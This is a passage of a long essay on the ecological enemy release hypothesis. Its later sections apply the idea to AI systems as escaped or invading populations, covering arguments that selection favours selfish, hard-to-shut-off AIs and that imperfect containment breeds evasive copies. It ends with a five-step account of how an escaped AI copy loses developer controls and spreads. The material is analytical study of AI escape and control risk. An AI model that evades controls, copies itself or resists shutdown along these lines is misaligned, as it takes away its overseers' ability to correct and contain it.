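This corresponds to 43% of the comparison level. If the log ratios follow a normal distribution and 36% of them are above zero, then zero must be about 0.36 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation is therefore 0.85 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.4. That spread is so wide that only half of the contrasts would lie between 9% and 212% of the comparison level.

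Some of this spread is sampling error. A researcher who examines ten fish may find more parasites on the introduced ones by chance. The abstract does not give the share of the variation due to sampling error, but the table shows how the estimated spread of true differences depends on that share.

| Share of variance due to sampling error | Standard deviation of true log ratios | True contrasts with more pressure on the introduced population | Middle half of true contrasts, as a percentage of the comparison level |
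|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 36% | 9% to 212% |
| Half | 1.7 | 31% | 14% to 132% |
| Three-quarters | 1.2 | 24% | 19% to 95% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.75 | 13% | 26% to 71% |

Even if three-quarters of the variance were sampling error, about one introduced population in four would truly be under more pressure than its comparison population. This estimate assumes a normal distribution, and a few extreme results could make the real distribution quite different. The 36% is a direct count and does not depend on that assumption.

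The two designs do differ on average, which puzzled Colautti and colleagues, but the difference explains only about 2% of the variance among contrasts by the same calculation. If the designs have equal spreads, about 30% of biogeographic contrasts and 41% of community contrasts would be reversed.

So much variation also makes it less surprising that Xirocostas and colleagues found a sevenfold difference in damage across 16 plants, while ten species in Galmán and colleagues' survey showed no escape. If individual log ratios have a standard deviation of 2.4, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.75, or a factor of two in either direction. Small surveys can therefore give very different averages even when they draw on the same distribution.

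If we know only that a species is introduced, the average gives us weak grounds to expect that it is under less enemy pressure, and the opposite would not be surprising. A better prediction would require knowing which species experience strong release, and researchers have had little success in predicting this. *In poor taste* tested ten leaf traits on the 16 European plants in Australia, and none predicted how much damage a plant had escaped.

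Predicting whether the escape improves performance is harder still. Brian and Catford (2023), in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, argue that the effect on performance is the product of enemy impact, enemy diversity and host adaptation. If these factors literally multiply, a low value for any one makes the benefit small, so two species that lose the same number of enemies can gain very different amounts. The framework also lists seven circumstances that modify these factors, such as time since introduction, the type of enemy and the resources available. Species differ in all of these, which would help explain the wide spread.

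More enemy pressure on an introduced species doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading, either. Dickie and colleagues argue that some invasive plants grow fast enough to withstand heavy attack while supporting large populations of generalist enemies, which then attack slower-growing native plants. They illustrate this with a model of two plants that don't compete for resources. The native plant survives alongside its enemies until a fast-growing invader arrives. The enemies then multiply on the invader, and the native population falls sharply. A reversed contrast would then help explain the invader's success. The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

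### Which contrasts reach the average

A meta-analysis can only average published contrasts. Colautti and colleagues suspect that ecologists are more likely to study enemy release in species where they already have reason to think missing enemies matter. They also note that studies of only a few host species tend to produce positive results. Both tendencies would exaggerate the average.

Dickie and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Ecologists mostly study long-established invaders, because those species have obvious effects and enough populations to sample. Invaders accumulate enemies over time, so some of these species may have had a large early advantage that disappeared before anyone measured it.

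Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, could greatly exaggerate the pooled reduction in enemy pressure. Suppose the true enemy pressure on introduced species is 82% of the level at home, and each study estimates the log ratio with a standard error of 0.3. If journals published only the significant reductions, a tenth of the studies would appear, and their average would be 48% of the home level, not 82%.

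More than a third of contrasts in the literature on enemy release point the other way, so this extreme case does not describe it. A milder bias is still possible, especially if researchers report contrary results alongside a supportive main finding. Comparing small studies with large ones can help detect bias, since researchers are more likely to leave a small study with a dull result unpublished. In Meijer and colleagues' comparison of insect species on neighbouring plants, the average difference is 1.34 in the seven pooled datasets with fewer than ten plant species and 0.58 in the other nine.

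Publication bias would produce that pattern, but the small datasets are so imprecise that chance could also explain it. The pattern has little effect on the pooled estimate of 0.67, because the largest dataset, with 151 plant species, supplies over a third of the weight and has a difference of 0.77.

Another problem is that treating related results as independent makes the average look more precise than it is. A well-known invader may appear in many studies, and a single study may report damage, insect numbers and growth for the same plants. Ten of Meijer and colleagues' 68 datasets came from one article, including two of the four in the worked example above. If, for example, Zeng and colleagues' 691 contrasts came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would contain as much information about the average as 230 independent contrasts. The standard error would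 be 1.7 times as large as if all 691 were independent. Analysts can allow for this by modelling the groups, but more measurements of the same few invaders will not show what happens to other species.

### The missing effect on fitness

The non-significant result for fitness bears most directly on whether losing enemies explains success. Zeng and colleagues conclude from it that having fewer enemies does not always make a host fitter. That is a fair reading, but the result does not show that the average effect is zero, because data compatible with no effect may also be compatible with a useful one.

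Houndstongue provides a sense of scale. Its 35% gain in seed from insecticide in Germany, compared with no gain in Montana, is a difference of 0.30 in log ratios. The number of independent contrasts needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect E is roughly

n = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ E)²

If the log ratios for fitness have a standard deviation of 1, detecting an average effect of 0.30 takes about 90 contrasts. If they vary as much as Zeng and colleagues' whole collection does, it takes nearly 500. A fairly large synthesis could therefore miss an average benefit as large as the one in houndstongue.

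Other losses may also hide a benefit from losing enemies. Plants depend on mutualists, species such as pollinators that help the plant and benefit in return. *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis* (Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of these partnerships and found that plants interact with 1.9 times as many mutualist species at home as in their introduced range. If a plant gains 20% more seed by leaving its herbivores behind and loses 20% by leaving its pollinators behind, it will produce 4% less seed than at home (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). A comparison of total seed production would miss the benefit of escaping herbivores, but an experiment that excluded herbivores in both ranges could detect it.

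Even a precise average of zero would not rule out strong release in particular species. Enemies might hold back some species mainly at home and others mainly abroad, and the two effects would cancel out. The average could also underestimate the benefit for aquatic invaders, because most experiments in both ranges have used land plants, which enemies tend to affect less than aquatic species.

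## Checking whether release separates invaders from harmless arrivals

Liu and colleagues compared insect damage on native, invasive and harmless introduced species of *Eugenia*, a genus of trees and shrubs, in South Florida in 2007. The invasive and harmless introduced species both had less damage than the native ones, and did not differ from each other. Lighter damage therefore cannot explain why only some of these introduced species became invasive, unless the same damage harms some of them more than others. Comparing only the invasive and native species would have seemed to support enemy release.

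Schultheis (2015), in *The Role of Biotic Interactions in Biological Invasions*, separates the prediction that invasive species suffer less from enemies than native species do from the prediction that they suffer less than harmless introduced species do. Many studies group all introduced species together, so they can test only the first. The second is the one that bears on invasiveness, and the evidence on it is divided. Two studies that Cappuccino and Carpenter published in 2005 support it, as does Mitchell and Power's finding that the plants most fully released from disease were most widely reported as harmful.

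### The introductions that failed

Harmless introduced species are only part of the control group, because most introductions die out. A plant that disappeared a century ago left nothing to survey, so nobody knows whether it had escaped its enemies. Studying only the survivors can hide a real effect of release. Suppose people introduce 2,000 species and half of them have escaped their enemies:

| | Released | Not released |
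|---|---|---|
| Species introduced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Species that establish | 150 | 50 |
| Species that become invasive | 15 | 5 |

Release triples a species' chance of establishing, and therefore of becoming invasive. But 75% of the invasive species were released, and so were 75% of the harmless established ones (135 of 180). A study that compared only these two groups would find no difference in release. The effect appears only when established species are compared with those that failed to establish, of which 47% were released.

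Studying only species that established can also make release look less useful than it is. A species that established without escaping its enemies probably had some other strength, such as fast growth, which may later help it spread. Researchers would then be comparing released species with an unusually vigorous group.

Blackburn, Cassey and Duncan (2020) argue in *Colonization pressure* that ecologists cannot explain why one region has more introduced species than another without knowing how many species people brought to each, information that is often missing.

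Botanic gardens partly solve the problem, because they keep alive plants that have never established in the surrounding country. If lighter damage helped plants to naturalise, the naturalised species in Ivison and colleagues' survey should have had less damage than the others. The survey found no clear difference overall, and in Trondheim, the only garden with any sign of one, the naturalised plants had more damage. But garden plants that have not naturalised may never have had the chance to escape, so they are not necessarily failures. The naturalised plants may also have had less damage when they first spread and gained insects since.

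### Fungi on North American plants in Europe

Mitchell and Power studied European plants in the United States. Van Kleunen and Fischer (2009), in *Release from foliar and floral fungal pathogen species*, studied 140 North American plant species in Europe. They used a global database of fungi and host plants to find out which leaf and flower fungi these species had left behind, and whether the species that had left more behind were more widespread in Europe.

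On average, 58% of the fungi recorded on these plants in North America were missing from them in Europe. However, many of the missing fungi live in Europe but have so far been reported only on other plants there. When van Kleunen and Fischer counted those fungi as present, the loss fell to 10.3%.

The true figure is probably between the two. Some of these fungi may infect the introduced plants unnoticed, while others may belong to strains that can't infect them. Most of the fungi the plants escaped were also rare in the plants' native range, where they affect only a few populations, so losing them may not have helped the plants much.

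The plants that had escaped a larger share of their fungi were less widespread in Europe, the opposite of what enemy release predicts. But the cause could run the other way, because a plant that spreads meets more fungi. A similar pattern appears in small plant-eaters such as leaf miners, gall midges and aphids. Leipzig University (2025) reports that the number of these species on an introduced plant in Europe depends far more on how widely the plant has spread and how long it has grown there than on where it came from or how closely it is related to native plants.

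A plant could therefore have spread at first because it lacked fungi, but have plenty by the time anyone compares the lists. Van Kleunen and Fischer's result is good evidence that the most widespread plants are not the most released from fungi now, but much weaker evidence about what started their spread.

### Invasive, harmless and native plants in the same field

Growing the plants together removes some of these difficulties, because every species then faces the same local enemies at the same density. In *No release for the wicked*, Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015) planted 25 native, 25 harmless introduced and 11 invasive species in an old field in Michigan and scored damage from insects and browsing mammals for three years.

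The invasive species had the most insect damage of the three groups. Introduced plants that occupied a larger area also had more damage, whether the team measured that area in Michigan, in five Midwestern states or in the whole country. Insect damage was higher on harmless species that had been in Michigan longer. The invasive species showed no such trend, though a trend would have been hard to detect with only 11 species.

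Since damage is a poor guide to how much enemies harm a plant, Schultheis also ran a three-year experiment on 50 species, protecting some of the plants from insects, mammals and fungal disease. If invasive plants had already escaped their enemies, they should have gained the least from this protection, but the three groups gained about equally. Release was strongest in the species that had arrived most recently, so Schultheis allows that it may help some species early in an invasion, even though the invasive plants in this field did not show it.

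Dawson, Bottini and colleagues (2014) compared the same three groups in *Little evidence for release from herbivores as a driver of plant invasiveness*. They grew 7 invasive, 8 harmless introduced and 14 native species in pots in a field in Bern. They treated half the plants with pesticides against insects and slugs for ten weeks, and gave some plants in each half extra fertiliser.

The pesticides added about 1.1 grams of dry weight to the average plant, about 4% of its weight, and the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they gained. But herbivores in this garden were taking very little from any of the groups, so any difference between them would have been small.

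Herbivores had damaged 20% of the leaves on unsprayed native plants and significantly fewer on invasive ones, which fits enemy release. But the difference in damage between invasive and harmless introduced species was not significant. The accepted manuscript puts damage at 13% for the invasive plants and 7% for the harmless ones. Those two figures may be swapped, because the manuscript also reports that pesticides lowered damage by about 8 percentage points on the harmless species, which would be hard if damage started at only 7%, and by about 1 point on the invasive species.

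The invasive plants' advantage over native ones disappeared when Dawson and colleagues corrected for plant size. Bigger plants had a smaller share of their leaves damaged, and without fertiliser the invasive plants weighed about 1.7 times as much as the native ones. Correcting for size would be a mistake if the invasive plants were bigger because herbivores had left them alone, but that seems unlikely, because a pesticide effect of 4% cannot account for a size difference of about 70%.

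The experiment's main weakness is that specialists were scarce. All eight aphid species on the plants were generalists, as were the slugs and snails. The native plants were therefore missing some of their usual enemies, and an invader cannot gain an advantage over its neighbours by escaping specialists if the neighbours have escaped theirs too. Dawson and colleagues also point out that the pots may have kept out below-ground herbivores.

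### Why the harmful plants in America looked more released

None of these three studies found the pattern that Mitchell and Power reported. Several differences might explain why, including how each study measured success. Van Kleunen and Fischer used the area a plant occupies, and a plant picks up new pathogens as it spreads. Mitchell and Power used reports of harm, which also depend on how much trouble a plant causes where it grows. A plant can grow on every roadside in a country without anyone calling it a pest. The garden experiments relied on expert judgements of which species are invasive, and in Switzerland those species were generally also more widespread.

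The direction of travel may also matter. European plants had 84% fewer fungus species in the United States than in Europe, even counting the fungi they gained after arriving. North American plants in Europe escaped at most 58% of their fungi, and perhaps as little as 10%. If Europe already has most of the fungi that attack North American plants, release cannot explain much of why some of those plants succeed there and others don't.

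The studies also differ in scale and in the type of enemy they measured. A national disease list covers pathogens that a plant meets anywhere in its range, but a field in Michigan or Bern contains only the enemies that live nearby. Mitchell and Power counted fungi and viruses, whereas the garden surveys scored damage from animals. Quite possibly, escape from disease separates harmful plants from harmless ones and escape from insects does not. Schultheis's 50-species experiment comes closest to testing this. It found no such separation when plants were protected from fungal disease, but it protected them from insects and mammals at the same time.

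Small sample size is a less convincing explanation. Studies of only seven or eleven invasive species could easily miss a modest advantage, but that does not explain why the Michigan invaders had *more* insect damage than the other two groups.

Mitchell and Power's correlation may also arise because some kinds of plant have more enemies to lose. Among 243 European plants naturalized in the United States, species from moist habitats had more fungi at home than species from dry ones, and species from nitrogen-rich soils had more viruses than species from nitrogen-poor ones. Fast-growing plants that compete strongly for light and nutrients had over four times as many fungi and viruses as plants that tolerate harsh conditions. Plants from rich habitats also escaped more pathogens when they moved to America than plants from poor habitats, which had few to lose.

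We would also expect these plants to become weeds on farmland even if they had lost no enemies. So fast growth could explain part of the link between release and harm by raising both. Growth rate and release could also work together, with fast growers gaining the most from release because enemies had held them back the most. This is called the resource–enemy release hypothesis.

Tests of this prediction in the introduced range have not supported it so far. In the Bern experiment, fertiliser did not change how much plants gained from pesticides. A 2013 study by Dostál and colleagues, summarised in Norris-Tull's *Enemy Release Hypothesis (ERH)* (2020), compared nine introduced species with their native relatives at Czech sites that ranged from poor to fertile. Introduced plants tended to have fewer kinds of damage than their relatives on poor ground and more kinds on fertile ground, the reverse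 of the prediction. But both studies compared plants with their neighbours, so they could not show how much a fast-growing plant had gained since leaving its native range.

### Native herbivores that suppress newcomers

Enemies might instead separate invaders from harmless arrivals by attacking most newcomers so heavily that few spread. *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions* (Parker, Burkepile and Hay, 2006) pooled 63 field experiments that manipulated herbivores, on more than 100 introduced plant species. Where native herbivores could feed, introduced plants made up a 28% smaller share of the vegetation and were 15% less abundant in absolute terms, according to Georgia Tech's *Invasive Exotic Plants Helped by Natural Enemies* (2006).

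Introduced herbivores, such as the cattle, goats and rabbits brought by settlers, had the opposite effect, raising introduced plants' share of the vegetation by nearly 70%. Parker and colleagues argue that plants are worst at resisting generalist herbivores they did not evolve with. American bison would therefore do more damage to European grasses, and European cattle to American ones. If they are right, some introduced plants do well because their old enemies were introduced too and ate the native plants competing with them.

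Native vertebrates reduced the survival of introduced plants three to five times as much as native invertebrates did. A deer often kills a plant that an insect would only have stunted. Research on enemy release has concentrated on specialist insects, so it may have missed some of the enemies that matter most to introduced plants.

Ricciardi and Ward (2006), in *Comment on "Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions"*, reanalysed the data on native herbivores by comparing introduced plants that had a native relative in the same genus with those that did not. On the logarithmic scale that meta-analysts use, native herbivores' effect was 5.8 times as large on plants without such a relative. For example, if herbivores reduced the survival of plants with native relatives by 10%, they would reduce the survival of the others by 46%. The pattern held separately for vertebrate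 and invertebrate herbivores. Ricciardi and Ward suggest that plants with native relatives share those relatives' effective defences against the local herbivores.

This goes against Darwin's expectation that newcomers without close relatives do better partly because local herbivores find them harder to exploit. His expectation may still hold for specialist insects, which often depend on a particular plant family. The 91 experiments in the reanalysis came from only 18 studies, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each experiment came from a separate study.

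Parker and colleagues' results show that a newcomer can meet effective enemies, and are probably the best evidence that biotic resistance is common in plants. But they do not rule out enemy release, because all the comparisons were between plots with and without herbivores in the introduced range. A plant that loses 28% to native herbivores there might have lost 60% to its enemies at home, in which case it has experienced both enemy release and biotic resistance.

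Heavy attack does not necessarily stop an invader either. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* describes an experiment that combined 39 plant species with 20 species of plant-eating invertebrates. The introduced plants dominated despite their herbivores. The researchers looked for signs that herbivores shared with neighbouring plants were holding those neighbours back, and found none. They think the introduced plants grew fast enough to outpace the damage.

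### How many arrived, and on what ground

The best-supported rival explanation for why some introductions succeed is the number of individuals released, which ecologists call propagule pressure. A small group can die out because of a cold week or plain bad luck. If each founder independently has a 1% chance of starting a line that lasts, ten founders establish a population about 10% of the time, a hundred do so 63% of the time, and five hundred almost always succeed. Real founders aren't independent, since animals need mates and one storm can kill them all, but larger releases are still more likely to succeed.

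Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* and described the number of individuals introduced as a consistent determinant of establishment. The studies they reviewed cover invertebrates, herbs, long-lived trees, and vertebrates on land and in water. Birds are an especially useful test because historical records include many failed introductions. Moulton and Cropper argued in 2019 that a worldwide set of these records showed no effect of founder numbers. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues reanalysed the same records in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* and found a strong effect. They attributed the earlier result to flawed statistics.

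Founder numbers also complicate every test of enemy release, because a larger group brings more parasites. Ten founders will probably leave behind a parasite that infects 5% of their population, but a hundred will almost certainly bring it. With the 1% chance above, the group of ten would also usually fail, while the group of a hundred would usually establish. Across many introductions, the successful species would tend to have lost the fewest parasites, even if losing parasites helped them. A study that leaves out founder numbers is therefore biased against enemy release, and few plant studies have good records of how many seeds arrived.

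The number of individuals introduced matters most for getting established, however, and an established species can still stay scarce. Enemies may matter more in determining whether it becomes abundant. *Propagule pressure* (2006), a meta-analysis of what distinguishes successful invaders, tested 13 characteristics and found only three that were consistent across studies. One was that abundant introduced species tend to be less affected by enemies. This favours enemy release, although it cannot show whether the species became abundant because enemies affected them less.

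Invasive species may also differ from harmless introduced ones in how they respond to competition. Schultheis pooled experiments that removed competitors, enemies or helpful partners from native, harmless introduced and invasive species. Removing enemies helped all three groups about equally, but competition reduced the performance of native and harmless introduced species and generally did not affect invasive ones. In Bern, fertiliser increased the weight of invasive plants by 91% and of harmless introduced plants by 62%, which suggests that invaders are better at using a sudden supply of nutrients.

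Disturbance often creates that supply by killing the plants that were using the nutrients and leaving bare ground. There is no general estimate of how disturbance compares with enemy release, but there are good individual cases. Houndstongue's response to disturbed soil contributed more to its abundance in Montana than its escape from insects did. Common ragweed, a North American plant that has spread across much of Europe, may be an even clearer example.

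Ragweed has plainly lost enemies. Genton and colleagues found in 2005 that herbivores attacked it far more in Canada than in France, as Norris-Tull reports. In their experimental gardens, the less-attacked plants in France grew faster but were not larger or more vigorous. When MacDonald and Kotanen kept enemies off ragweed in its native range, the leaves had less damage, but the plants did not grow or reproduce better, according to Dawson and colleagues. That experiment did not show whether enemies matter to seeds and seedlings. But ragweed has also expanded dramatically within North America, where it still has its native enemies, because people keep disturbing the ground it grows on.

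## What has been argued about AI systems as escaped or invading populations

A rogue AI acts outside the control of its developers and operators and against their wishes. Several writers have compared such systems to weeds, feral animals or invasive species, usually for reasons that have little to do with natural enemies. In the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018), the former diplomat Joelle Jenny imagined companies giving ordinary optimisation programs the ability to hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, move between systems and rewrite their own code. The programs would then vary, spread and clog memory and bandwidth, even if nobody intended harm. Jenny asked whether people would control them any better than they control the invading plants in their gardens. In 2021, *Robot Evolution* argued that evolving robots could do serious harm with only animal-level intelligence, because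 large numbers of them might cooperate as ants and wasps do.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three, because developers will build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

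He then argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more options, so it will generally do better and more companies will copy it. Hendrycks (2023) extends this argument to off switches in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. He expects people to come to depend on systems that they are unlikely to turn off, which selects against those that are easy to turn off.

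Hendrycks bases the formal side of his argument on the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the equation is:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all systems are selfish and half are docile. If selfish systems leave 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that docile ones leave, the selfish share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one round. If the rates are reversed, it falls to 45.5%. The equation holds in both cases, so Hendrycks needs separate evidence that selfish systems will leave more copies.

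He compared AIs to invasive species in an interview with Fox News Digital. After describing how AIs would automate more and more jobs, he said that "in the long run, AIs could be thought of as an invasive species", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *In Darwinian twist, AI could go 'Terminator' and gain upper hand*. The abstract of his paper is more general and refers to the advantage that selfish species typically have over species that are altruistic to others.

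In both places, he describes a superior competitor that people have let in themselves, and neither statement depends on the competitor having escaped its natural enemies. The paper also treats the sudden escape of one all-powerful AI from a laboratory as less likely than the gradual spread of many systems as people hand over more of their work.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, *PNAS* published *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they define evolvable AI as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems are good and control which ones reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises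 in an open environment, and whatever copies itself most successfully becomes common.

Artificial evolution and digital ecosystems already exist in some form. Engineers have used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions, since the 1960s. In Tierra, a digital ecosystem that its researchers keep closed off from other computers, small programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

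Müller's team argue that breeding AI will be less safe than breeding animals has been. Farmers selected for traits such as milk or fur, which did not affect how well they could control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them or escape. The team also doubt that a system must be more intelligent than people to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence.

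The argument most relevant to escape is that if people try to stop AI systems from reproducing and sometimes fail, the next generation will tend to come from the systems best at evading control. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

Strong but imperfect containment selects for evasion faster than weak containment does. Suppose a measure deletes 90% of ordinary copies in each round but only 50% of evasive ones, and all survivors then multiply at the same rate. If one copy in 1,000 is evasive at the start, about three-quarters are after five rounds. With a weaker measure that deletes 10% of ordinary copies and no evasive ones, evasive copies would take 66 rounds to reach half the population from the same starting share.

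However, selection can favour evasive copies only if some exist. Suppose 1,000 ordinary copies face the stronger measure, and five new copies replace each survivor. The population halves every round and produces about 1,000 new copies before it dies out. The chance that at least one of them can evade the measure is about 0.1% if each new copy has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring that ability, and about 63% if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Imperfect control can therefore eliminate a small population if it starts early and evasion is hard to discover.

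AI systems might discover evasion more easily than bacteria do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems could pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design, without depending on chance mutations. Rob Brooks's commentary *The evolution of AI*, published by Open Forum, compares this with how bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might work out which ability it lacks and then find code that supplies it.

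Müller's team recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. News coverage added the comparison with invasive species. TechRadar ran the headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, but the phrase appears in neither the article's text nor the institute's announcement.

### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they deny that this makes AIs likely to be selfish, because people with foresight choose which systems to copy. They call this domestication, and argue that people can select for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market. In terms of the Price equation, docile systems may leave more copies because customers prefer them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks,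 however, that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they were superintelligent and "went feral", meaning they reproduced without human supervision.

Müller's team object that development is too decentralised to count as domestication. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weights model, because its weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, are public. Some users will select for models that evade filters or attack computers. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people are choosing the traits. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without any central plan, and their different aims produced different traits.

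That reply explains where the traits come from, but is little reassurance about escape. A model that a criminal has bred to evade detection would still be good at it if the criminal lost control. Boudry also points out that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control. But playing chess better doesn't help a program copy itself or get past a security system, whereas writing and debugging code might.

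His case is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which Müller's team cite as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The agents don't reproduce in the wild, and their success depends largely on their scores in two sets of coding tests that people chose.

A reader commenting under the essay adds that after generations without human control, feral dogs still resemble the animals people bred. An escaped AI might likewise keep the docility its developers selected for, at least at first.

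### What decades of malware suggest

Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases them. He also accepts that attempts to destroy them would select for those that are hardest to destroy. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, and he expects feral AIs would be very hard to eliminate completely.

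Boudry doubts that feral AIs would overwhelm the world. He considers computer viruses the closest existing comparison. A new virus may spread quickly because defenders don't recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to evade antivirus software, but defenders update their tools long before every computer is infected. This contest has lasted for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Boudry expects a similar contest between feral AIs and defenders, who would have obedient AIs to help them. He thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only if a system improved itself so fast that it won permanently before anyone could respond.

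Ecologists would call this an argument from biotic resistance. It does not depend on the escaped system still facing any of its old restraints. The history of malware shows that capable defenders already exist outside AI companies and that they adapt. It is weaker evidence about how they would cope with a program that redesigns itself, because most malware has relied on people for its major improvements.

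Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. But some of the worst exceptions come from invasions. Crayfish plague, caused by a North American parasite, reached Europe around 1860 and devastated the native crayfish, which had no evolved defence against it. Feral AIs would also be new to the people and systems defending against them. However, human defenders can share a fix within days, while crayfish need many generations to evolve resistance.

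### Precaution and measurable thresholds

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's reply together with the original team's answer. Boudry argued that the team had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts consider the collapse of society possible. They also say that current AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they do not claim that these systems evolved the ability.

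Boudry objects that precaution can cause harm. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and so caused tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. He allows for a narrower precautionary principle against truly catastrophic and irreversible risks, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore disagree more about how close the danger is than about whether to prevent it. However, complete central control over reproduction would go much further than such a ban, and could restrict open-weights models that nobody has designed to replicate.

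Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong because developers increasingly judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. The formula for the chance that a survey misses a parasite also applies here. If a system fails dangerously in one run out of 100,000, then 10,000 independent test runs will miss the failure about 90% of the time, while a million runs in ordinary use would produce about ten failures. Boudry replies, correctly, that animal breeders also selected traits without understanding the genes behind them, but a breeder's mistakes seldom spread as quickly as a software update.

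Neither side specifies how to tell when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds and propose that developers assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether anything changes them, such as retraining or self-modification
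- whether rewards, market success or evasion favour some versions over others
- whether the system can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to withhold release if, for example, a system can acquire cloud computing without supervision. These rules would be easier to audit than the general distinction between breeders and ecosystems. But they do not say how often a system must succeed at copying itself, or how long its changes must persist, before it crosses a threshold. One possible measure is the average number of working copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If that average stays below one, the population eventually dies out, as an infection would.

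### Breeding resistance and leaving controls behind

Müller's team argue that controls breed resistance. This claim is easy to confuse with the enemy release argument, which would be that an escaped system leaves its controls behind.

| | Controls breed resistance | An escaped system leaves its controls behind |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The systems | Their surroundings |
| Role of control | Continues, but misses some copies | Weakens or stops after escape |
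| Inherited differences between copies | Necessary | Unnecessary, since an unchanged copy can benefit |
| Timing | Builds up over rounds of removal and copying | Begins at once and may fade as new defenders adapt |
| Closest biological case | Antibiotic resistance | Enemy release |

The two claims cannot both hold for the same control at the same time. A measure that no longer reaches an escaped system cannot delete its less evasive copies, so it cannot select for evasion. But both claims can be true in sequence. A system might first escape its developer's controls, then face outside defenders who delete most of its copies and so select for the ones they miss. The developer's controls might also favour versions that are good at escaping, which would make the initial escape more likely.

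Evidence about one claim therefore doesn't settle the other. Resistant bacteria in hospitals don't show that an introduced weed has escaped the insects that eat it in its native range, and the mixed evidence for enemy release gives no reason to doubt that imperfect control selects for evasion.

### The enemy release argument for AI

Web searches turned up no work that applies the enemy release hypothesis to AI by name, though some may exist. The closest work found is *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, which uses rabbits in Australia as an example of an invasive species. The argument about AI therefore has to be built from the ecological version.

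For the enemy release argument, an AI system has escaped only when a working copy runs on computers that its developer cannot shut down. The developer's own computers are the native range, and outside computers are the introduced range. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached the public internet in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the attack was not an escape by this definition.

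The controls that correspond to natural enemies act on an AI system from outside. Developers can monitor it, limit its permissions, stop it, retrain it or delete it. Training also makes a system refuse certain requests, but these habits are more like an animal's temperament than its parasites, because they are stored in the weights and every copy has them.

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has five steps, matching the five links in the ecological hypothesis:

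1. On the developer's computers, outside controls are what prevent the system from copying itself and gathering resources. Its training alone would not stop it.
2. These controls depend on access to the computers running the system, so an escaped copy loses nearly all of them at once.
3. Outside defenders do not replace them. Their tools are designed for human intruders and ordinary malware, they protect separate networks, and none of them can retrain the system.
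4. With less control, copies last longer and acquire more computing power, so their number grows.
5. The loss of control is a main reason why this system spreads widely when most escaped software does not.

Heger and colleagues' definition of enemy release requires only that reduced pressure from enemies contribute to an invader's success. For AI, that claim would be almost impossible to refute, because losing an off switch must help an escaped program at least a little. The claim worth testing is that control weakens enough for copies to multiply faster than defenders remove them.

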